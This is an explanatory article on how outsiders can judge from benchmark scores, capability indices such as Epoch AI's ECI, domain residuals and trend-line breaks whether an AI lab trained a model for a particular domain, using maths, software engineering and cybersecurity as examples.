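# Inferring from benchmark scores whether an AI lab trained a model for a particular domain

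## What counts as targeted training, and why anyone wants to infer it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release new versions of their large language models every few months and publish benchmark scores with each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and most benchmarks cover one domain, such as mathematics, programming or cybersecurity. Sometimes a new version does far better than the last one in a particular domain. The developer may have trained it for that domain, or the model may have improved at nearly everything, including that domain. Outsiders who want to know which happened usually have only the scores and whatever the developer has chosen to publish.

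OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive hacking ability, ran it on FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 security challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of them and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. A month before, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported significant advances in both cybersecurity and agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps by itself). One would expect the two domains to rise together if the model had improved across the board, but also if OpenAI had trained it hard on both, or perhaps on code alone.

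Developers rarely publish enough to settle whether they trained a model for a particular domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, but its section on training data lists the sources in one sentence, without proportions: material from the public internet, datasets both public and private, and synthetic data that other models produced. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on the release, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

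Targeted training here means training that a developer does to improve a model in one domain or on one kind of task. General improvement is a gain from changes not aimed at that domain, such as more computing power, better data overall or a better training method.

### How developers train a model, and where a domain can enter

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model whose developers released its training data. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text in "midtraining", then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend how much text it can handle at once. The developers built the datasets for the stages after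 pretraining to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning, among other skills. Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, so a deliberate push towards a domain can be a small part of training.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a plainer case. After pretraining, Steerling-8B's benchmark scores lagged furthest behind in maths and code. Its makers tried four data mixtures in short runs of 10 billion tokens each, compared the benchmark results, and adopted a mixture with extra code because it was the only one that improved every score. They then trained on 150 billion tokens. This is targeted training by the definition above.

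Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for maths and web search, supervised fine-tuning establishes how the model responds, and reinforcement learning improves its ability in single domains such as maths and code. When a program can check the result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes RLVR as particularly effective in mathematics, coding and symbolic reasoning, where such checks are available.

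*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses a variant of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. The paper applies this method separately to five domains, and then once to a mixture of all five, with a reward function suited to each kind of task. Targeting a domain at this stage therefore requires a set of problems and a way to check the answers. In a mixed run, a lab might target a domain just by giving it a larger share of each batch, so targeting is a matter of degree.

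Cybersecurity suits the method. In ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks on which Anthropic tested Opus 5, the test environment generates a new secret string and stores it where the model isn't authorised to access it. The model succeeds by reading the string. A developer could reward success on tasks like this during training as easily as a tester can count it.

### From test items to no targeting at all

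The narrowest form of targeted training is training on the test items themselves. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. It can happen by accident, because benchmarks appear on the same web that developers crawl for text. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) counts paraphrased and reformatted items as contamination. It excludes practice on other examples of the same task, though its experiments suggest that such practice can help about as much. In these experiments, one copy of GPT-2 Large was further pretrained on a dataset's test items and another on an equally large set of similar items from outside the test. Both were then fine-tuned on the ordinary training set. On summarisation, the two mostly scored about the same. GPT-2 Large is a small, old model, and a modern one may well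 memorise more. Still, the result is a reason not to take a high score as proof that the test had leaked.

A developer can also train on tasks made to resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt include this in what they call "training on the test task" (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). They hold that such training, unlike contamination, is not malpractice. One of their examples is StableLM 2, whose developer rewrote some of the pretraining data to look more like question answering.

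Training for a whole domain is broader and doesn't have to aim at any particular test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", meaning work with documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

Choosing pretraining data by benchmark results is harder to classify. A team filters its web text one way, trains a model, looks at the scores, and filters again. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 settled their data mixtures through extensive trials of this sort, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out. Nobody on such a team need have decided to train for, say, science questions, yet the text that survives will suit whichever benchmarks the team was watching. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining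 Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) opens with the claim that "every data selection method inherently has a target", and the researchers tested what happens when a team makes the target explicit:

1. They converted benchmark examples and 10 million web documents into points in a common space, where similar texts lie close together.
2. They ranked the documents by closeness to the examples.
3. They trained a simple classifier to recognise high-ranking documents in the full corpus, and by default kept the top 10% of the text.

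They used only the benchmarks' training sets as targets and removed test items from the corpus. Across more than 500 models, selecting data this way matched the performance of a strong existing filter with roughly half the computing power, and it improved results on nine of ten tasks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports gains from a different way of matching text to target tasks.

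In the 2025 experiments, the researchers also aimed the selection at 39 other benchmarks, and the resulting models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. Models aimed at the original ten did best on those but lost some breadth. To an outsider reading scores, targeting many benchmarks at once therefore starts to look like general improvement, and the difference between the two depends partly on how broadly the developer aims.

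At the opposite extreme from targeted training, a developer does nothing to improve a model's ability in the domain, or even tries to reduce it. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cybersecurity tasks. It went further with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and experimented during training with ways to reduce cyber ability specifically.

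### Use of domain data and intent

People who ask whether a lab "trained for" a domain often conflate whether the model trained on a substantial amount of material from the domain with whether the developer included that material to improve the model's ability in the domain.

Benchmark scores are much better evidence of what a model was trained on than of why the developer used that data. A model learns the same things from a thousand repaired security flaws whether the developer collected them to improve its hacking or they came with the rest of a code archive. A score is evidence of intent only indirectly, when the gain is so large and narrow that stray data could hardly have caused it. Otherwise, inferring intent requires other evidence, such as documents or the developer's own statements.

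In the launch post for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks, which is a claim about what the model was trained on as well as what Anthropic intended. In the system card, it writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks, which would still be true if many security exercises had been included in general coding data. Both statements may well be accurate, but the second rules out less. A developer can also be mistaken about what it trained on, since altered copies of test items can get past the filters meant to remove them, as Palavalli and colleagues point out.

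### What turns on the answer

If a dangerous skill emerges as models improve in general, every lab that builds a capable enough model should expect the skill, whether or not the lab wants it, and should have safeguards ready before release. OpenAI already plans this way for hacking. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it said it was preparing as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its risk framework.

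Opus 5 is evidence for this view, if one accepts Anthropic's account that it avoided training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. On the company's OSS-Fuzz test, a model looks for flaws at about 830 entry points in open-source software and tries to exploit them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. Opus 5 produced fewer complete exploits than Mythos 5, 4 compared with 13. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced working exploits in 22 of 250 trials, Opus 5 in 131, and Mythos 5 in 221. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early checkpoints (saved states from the training run) on simulated networks and judged Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5.

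The remaining gap in exploitation does not by itself show that Mythos 5 received targeted training, because greater general ability could produce the same gap. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic attributes the security skills of the earlier Mythos Preview to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

If the skill needs targeted training, a lab can choose to withhold that training. The effect of doing so depends on how easily others can provide it. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-person team trained open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) for hacking and reached tenth place on the leaderboard of the CyberGym benchmark. Anthropic had by then dropped that benchmark because the best models scored too near the maximum. In that case, restraint by the leading labs would delay others from developing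 the skill, though perhaps not for long.

### Rival explanations and how to weigh them

When a domain score jumps, at least five explanations compete:

- The developer trained the model for the domain.
- The model improved generally, and the domain rose with everything else.
- Training in a neighbouring domain carried over. This is transfer, meaning improvement in one domain caused by training in another, as when practice in programming makes a model better at finding security flaws.
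- The model had met the test items, or had practised that kind of question, so the score rose by more than the underlying ability.
- The testers changed the tools, the prompts or the computing budget.

Several of these can act at once, and even a small change in testing can move a score. ExploitBench awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards a working exploit. Anthropic found that Opus 5 averaged 9.62 flags on its own and 10.14 when the testing software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early.

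A score can have several explanations, so the strength of a piece of evidence depends on how many times more probable it is under one explanation than under another. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model's cybersecurity score is well above what its general ability would predict, and that 60% of models with targeted training show such an excess, compared with 20% of models without targeted training. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of targeted training. Starting from a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4), they should move to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and still consider targeted training less likely than not.

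The 20% figure is an average over two groups. Perhaps a quarter of the models without targeted cyber training were trained heavily on programming, and half of those show the excess through transfer, compared with a tenth of the rest (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2). If the observer learns that this developer trained heavily on programming, the 60% should be compared with 50% instead of 20%. Assuming the 60% stays the same, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.2, and the same excess is almost no evidence of targeted cyber training.

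The lack of an excess is weak evidence that a model was not targeted. In the original example, 40% of targeted models show no excess, compared with 80% of the others, so its absence only halves the odds of targeting. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, and reports that its score on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string to find, rose from 67.4% to 77.6% over the previous Codex model. Its score also rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. Percentage points on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI was also trying to improve coding and computer use. Even so, someone with only these scores would probably not have picked out cybersecurity as a domain OpenAI had targeted.

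## Comparing a domain score with what general ability predicts

To call a domain score surprisingly high, an outsider has to estimate what the model would have scored if its developer had done nothing special for the domain. This estimate usually comes from the model's scores in other domains.

### Why a baseline is possible

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks have little in common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank on a maths benchmark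 almost as well as its rank on another maths benchmark does.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated measurements. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores.

Figures like these probably overstate how well anyone can predict a new model's score. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models come from many different years. Its data for METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank two models that far apart in the same order. Its data for Fiction.liveBench include only models from December 2024 onwards, so their ranking is more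 likely to differ from one test to another. Someone asking about targeted training usually wants to compare a new model with rivals from the same few months, and the correlations are weakest for such models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models into periods and applied principal component analysis to their benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. On four benchmarks, the largest component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. However, the later group has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would capture a large share of the variance even if the scores were random. The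 result fits the idea that models have become more specialised, but it is too weak to rely on, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI uses this to place models on a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have results on only some of them, so the method relies on models tested on more than one benchmark to compare how hard the benchmarks are. If several models were tested on both benchmark A and benchmark B, and all of them did worse on B, then B is harder. Knowing this makes it possible to compare a model tested only on A with a model tested only on B. The approach comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

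The formula for the score of a given model on a given benchmark is:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's general ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the benchmark's slope. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the difficulty from the ability. The result is positive if the model is more able than the benchmark is hard.
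2. Multiply by the slope.
3. Put the result through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Zero becomes 50%.

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

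| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Percentage points alone are a poor measure of how far a model exceeds expectations, because the slope of the curve differs between benchmarks. Near the middle of the curve, a model that beats its prediction by 10 percentage points has about 5 ECI points of unexplained ability on WeirdML, but only about 2 on ARC-AGI.

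Fitting the index means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the observed scores. The fit uses only those scores, not release dates, computing budgets or developers' names. The current version uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best guess. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. Epoch AI reports the average of each AI model's range as its ECI, along with a 90% interval.

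The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because stretching the scale makes no difference if the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record as of November 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the highest score rose by 24 points in about 15 months. At that pace, 5 ECI points correspond to roughly three months of progress at the frontier.

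*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of predicting scores from one number per model and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is good for such a simple formula, but the remaining 19% to 29% includes noise, differences in how testers ran the models, and any specialisation.

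### From one domain's scores to a residual

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to run the same calculation for one domain. It keeps the general index's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but uses only the model's scores from within the domain. It then fits a new value of C to those scores by minimising the squared errors between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The result is the model's ability as measured on that domain alone, such as its Math-ECI or, for software engineering, its SWE-ECI.

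The domain residual is this number minus the model's general ECI. A positive residual means the model does better in the domain than other models of similar general ability.

Take an invented model with a general ECI of 155, and a maths benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The difference between ability and difficulty is 5, and multiplying by the slope gives 0.5. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. Suppose the model actually scores 73%. To find the ability that would produce this score, run the formula backwards:

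C = D + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score)) = 150 + 10 × ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 160

On this benchmark the model performs like one with a general ECI of 160, so its domain residual is about 5. With several maths benchmarks, C would be the single value that best fits all of them.

Differences of this kind between real models can be large. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists models with their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-style maths test. Three of them have a general ECI of almost exactly 138.6, but Gemini 2.5 Flash (an April 2025 preview) scored 73%, o3-mini at its medium setting scored 64%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's apparent weakness in maths came from how the testers ran it. In a second entry, with a thinking budget of 27,000 tokens, it scored 69%, while its general ECI was only 2 points higher. The gap between its 40% and Gemini's 73% therefore doesn't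 show that Google trained for maths and Anthropic didn't.

Another pair from the list is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a general ECI of 113.6, scored 84% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Falcon-180B, with an ECI of 114.0, scored 54%. The Qwen model came out a year later and, as its name suggests, was meant for programming. Its training may have included a lot of mathematics, its training on code may have also improved its mathematics, or its training data may have contained problems very like those on the test. The residual measures how unusual the score is, but it would be the same size in each of these cases, so finding the cause takes other evidence.

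### How precise a residual is

The worked example treated the score of 73% as exact. If luck or a slightly different prompt had added 4 percentage points to that score, nearly 2 of the 5 ECI points of residual would be spurious, because each ECI point corresponds to a little over 2 percentage points in the middle of that benchmark's curve.

Scores near the top of the curve give a much less precise estimate of ability. On the same invented benchmark, raising a score from 95% to 97% appears to add more than 5 ECI points, the same effect as a rise of eleven percentage points in the middle. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this loss of precision for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. A score of 50% would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points either way, and a score of 95% only to within 4. According to the post, its exact curves should not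 be taken seriously, since they assume the same amount of noise at every score level. Still, a residual that rests on nearly saturated benchmarks (those on which the best models score close to the maximum) deserves little trust.

Epoch AI partly guards against this. It publishes a domain ECI only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. Two is not many. To see what that does to the uncertainty, consider how Epoch AI calculates its 90% intervals:

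1. It draws one plausible set of difficulties and slopes from the general fit.
2. From the model's scores in the domain, it picks as many as there are, at random and with repeats allowed.
3. It refits the model's ability to the scores it picked.
4. It repeats the picking and refitting ten times for each of about 1,000 draws, and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

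Suppose a model has two maths scores, one implying an ability of 158 and the other 162. A quarter of the random picks will contain only the lower score and a quarter only the higher one, so the interval runs from 158 to 162, widened further by the uncertainty in the difficulties and slopes. If both scores instead imply 160, every pick gives 160, and the interval reflects only the uncertainty in the difficulties and slopes. That agreement could easily be luck, so a narrow interval from only two benchmarks isn't strong evidence of precision.

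People also tend to notice residuals because they are large. If an analyst checks 20 models in two domains and none is specialised, well-calibrated 90% intervals will still exclude zero for about four of the 40 residuals, two of them on the high side. An analyst who picks out the most striking residual after looking at all 40 should therefore give it less weight, though there is less reason to do so if they suspected that model and domain beforehand.

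The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a domain may involve several different abilities. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compares the abilities needed for many academic subjects with a general trait shared by all of them. Most subjects lie close to the general trait, and quantitative ones such as college mathematics and high-school physics depart from it the most. This suggests that maths is a good place to look for specialisation. But abstract algebra and college mathematics lie in opposite directions along the second most important dimension of difference between subjects, so swapping a few tests could noticeably change a "maths" residual.

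### Claude's profile

The best-documented pattern in these residuals comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimises more for code and less for tasks with images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

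Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written by Greg Burnham in November 2025, applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI instead of starting with a domain and asking which models do unusually well in it. The largest component, which captured about half the variance, is essentially general ability. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging among the most important benchmarks from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

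The next component was much smaller. Burnham compared it with the components of randomly generated data and judged it borderline significant. High scores on simulated office work (The Agent Company, with a weight of 0.42) and operating a computer (OSUniverse, 0.37, and OSWorld, 0.35) raise a model's value on this component. High scores on understanding video (VideoMME, −0.35), visual physics puzzles (VPCT, −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26) lower it. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

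The models separated by developer even though Burnham's analysis did not use information about who made them. Targeted training may not be the only cause, however. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these will often be other Claude models, so the estimates can make the family look more uniform than it may be. Models in a family also share things other than targeted training, such as their architecture and most of their pretraining data. A weak vision system in several generations of Claude would produce part of this pattern by itself. Burnham thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, but bases that judgement on Anthropic's public priorities as well as the scores.

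Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) confirmed the pattern with the domain-specific index. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, had a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI. Claude's Math-ECI had been lower than its general ECI, but the difference was within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Perhaps Anthropic began to train harder for maths, though more general training in reasoning could have had the same effect.

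These analyses all use largely the same scores from Epoch AI, so they are better treated as different descriptions of the same evidence than as independent confirmations. The pattern is fairly convincing because it persists across several generations of models, whereas a lucky score on one benchmark would not recur.

More recent residuals differ between the two leading American labs. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has a general ECI of 166, a Math-ECI of 170 and an SWE-ECI of 164. Its residuals are therefore about +4 in maths and −2 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has a general ECI of 164 and an SWE-ECI of 167, so its residual in software engineering is about +3. One or two noisy benchmarks could produce differences this small, but the earlier Claude models are a reason to take Fable 5.1's residual seriously.

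### When the baseline contains the domain

Epoch AI computes its maths and software engineering indices from benchmarks that are also part of the general ECI. Being unusually good at maths therefore raises a model's general ECI too, which makes the residual too small. The cybersecurity index is an exception, because the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

Including the domain's own benchmarks in the general score can shrink the residual considerably. Suppose a model is scored on eight equally weighted benchmarks and performs at 160 on the two in maths and at 150 on the rest. Its general ECI will be about 152.5, so its maths residual will be 7.5, although its real advantage in maths is 10. If four of the eight benchmarks were in maths, the residual would be only 5. An analyst with access to the benchmark scores can avoid the problem by estimating general ability from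 the benchmarks outside the domain.

The overlap also means that a strength in one domain must come with a shortfall in another, because general ability is roughly an average over all of a model's benchmarks. When Claude does better than expected in software engineering and worse than expected in maths, these are partly the same fact. If a developer neglected maths and images and gave code only the ordinary amount of attention, the model's general ECI would drop and its software engineering residual would rise. Epoch AI mentions the extreme case of a highly specialised model that gets a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

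A positive residual is evidence of how a developer divided its effort between domains, but much weaker evidence of how much effort it put into any one of them. A lab with a huge budget could train for every domain more heavily than a smaller lab trains for its speciality, and still show no residuals.

### Trends, and training that every lab does

A domain ECI compares models with one another. It can't show whether AI in general has been improving faster in that domain because, as Epoch AI explains, the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

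Suppose that whenever a model's general ability rises by 10 points, its maths ability rises by 15. Maths scores then climb quickly from weaker to stronger models. The general fit has no separate number for maths ability, so it accounts for the rapid climb by assigning steeper slopes to the maths benchmarks. The domain calculation reuses those slopes to convert maths scores back into abilities, so its estimates of maths ability also rise by only 10 points, and the faster progress in maths disappears. The calculation can still reveal a sudden jump by one model or a change in one family of models relative to the others.

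The choice of fixed points may distort the comparison further. Epoch AI says it scales its domain values, like its general ones, to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it does this separately in each domain, both models will always have a residual of zero, whatever their strengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an awkward choice for maths. In Epoch AI's list, its June 2024 version scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, while six other models with an ECI within 0.4 points of it scored between 8% and 29%. If its maths ability were really 125 and GPT-5's were 150, rescaling them to 130 and 150 would turn a maths ability of 170 into 166, a shift as large as GPT-6 Astra's whole residual.

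A more serious problem arises when every lab trains for the same domain. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, ten models from ten labs, each with a general ability of 150, would all score 50% if no lab trained for the domain. If all ten labs did, and the training added 10 points to each model's ability in the domain, every score would rise to 73%. An easier test would produce the same scores, so if these are the only results on the benchmark, the fit can't separate the two explanations. It would set the difficulty at 140, which predicts 73% for a model with an ability of 150, and all ten residuals would be zero.

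In symbols, if training adds an amount t to every model's ability in the domain, then

a((C + t) − D) = a(C − (D − t))

and the fitted difficulty falls by t. Epoch AI notes that its index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average. If nearly all models have practised a task, then their practice is part of that average.

If only five of the ten labs train for the domain, their models score 73% and the others 50%. The fitted difficulty is then about 145, which gives the trained models residuals of about +5 and the untrained ones about −5. The trained models look half as specialised as they are, and the labs that didn't train for the domain seem weak in it. A residual therefore reflects how much a lab trained for the domain compared with the typical lab in the data.

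Older models can help if testers have run them on the same benchmark. Scores from before labs began training for the domain keep the estimated difficulty from falling, so a sudden push by all the labs would appear as a jump in the newer models' residuals. But labs rarely all start in the same month. If they increase their efforts gradually while their models also improve in general, the fit will again treat most of the effect as a steeper slope. This comparison is impossible if a benchmark has results only from recent models.

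This is a concern for maths and software engineering, which developers as different as those of Olmo 3 and Steerling-8B have targeted. GPT-6 Astra's software engineering residual is slightly negative, even though OpenAI reported advances in agentic coding. If OpenAI's rivals were also training heavily for code, OpenAI could have put enormous effort into the domain and still got that residual.

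## Reading a jump between successive versions

A domain residual compares a model with its rivals at one moment, so it combines the effects of a developer's recent and older choices. Comparing a new version with earlier ones removes what the whole family shares and leaves what changed. The outsider then has to judge whether the change is unusually large and whether training for the domain caused it.

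### Points and months ahead of the trend

The usual yardstick is a straight line through the developer's earlier versions:

1. Place the versions on one scale, such as the ECI or a domain version of it, and plot each score against the release date.
2. Fit the line that minimises the squared vertical distances to the points.
3. Extend the line to the new version's release date and read off the predicted score.
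4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. Dividing the result by the line's slope converts points into time.

Anthropic does this on its own adaptation of the ECI, the AECI. It includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its points aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. A comment under the essay *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The line through eight leading Anthropic models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points. At that rate, Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months.

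These leads are less exact than they look because the scores are uncertain. In September 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The interval is 10.8 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These sets overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread would be only about half as large. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, the real uncertainty is larger than the published interval.

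The line is uncertain too, especially when a series is short. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight earlier versions came out three months apart and typically lie 1.5 points from their line. The standard formula for predicting a new point gives the ninth version a 95% range of about 4.7 points on either side of the line. With only four earlier versions and the same scatter, the range widens to about 10 points. An excess of 5.8 points would therefore be unusual after eight versions but not after four.

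Converting points into months also adds uncertainty about the rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues found that the best models from all labs combined improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, on the scale they used before Epoch AI rescaled it. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another. Across that interval, a gap of 0.2 units could represent 3.6 to 5.3 months of progress.

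### When the slope seems to change

A version that scores above the trend line may be a one-off step or the start of faster progress. To detect faster progress, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choose the breakpoint that best fits the scores, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. They count a ratio above 2 as an acceleration.

For leading models since 2023, the best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a ratio of about 1.95. Adding the sparse data from earlier years reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Ho and colleagues think the likely cause was the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the breakpoint came several months before the first of them, so if they were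 the cause, its estimated date is only approximate.

Ho and colleagues also tested the search on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered). Even if the search never missed a real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. The simulations included hundreds of models, far more than any single developer has released.

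Anthropic used a simpler version of this method for Mythos Preview. It tried three breakpoints, at the releases of the three preceding models, instead of searching for the best one. Growth after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before it. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes for two of these breakpoints. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

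Moving the break barely changes the earlier slope but changes the later one a lot, because so few models come after it. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, and over two months a slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to a gain of about 11 points. (The essay's reading of Anthropic's chart gives a gain of only about 8 points, so these figures are rough.) If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the same 11-point gain would have produced a slope of about 34 and halved the ratio to about 2.1.

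It matters a great deal which end of the range is right. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, which is a ratio of 2, and the range includes values above and below that. The essay also applies the ratios to the length of software tasks that models can complete, which had been doubling about every three months. That length would double every 1.6 months at the low end, growing 13-fold in half a year, and every 0.7 months at the high end, growing 380-fold.

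Later models fit neither slope. By September 2026, a slope of 28.8 would have put scores about 12 points above Mythos Preview's, and a slope of 67.4 about 28 points above. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 that month, compared with about 161 for Mythos Preview, according to the essay's reading of the April chart. Anthropic refits the scale for each report, but this moves scores by only a point or two. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the trend line upwards once, without making later progress faster. Nobody could have distinguished a one-time shift from faster progress with only one model after the break.

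The ratio also responds slowly to evidence against an acceleration, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a new record. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and was close to the old trend line, but it didn't change the ratio because it set no record.

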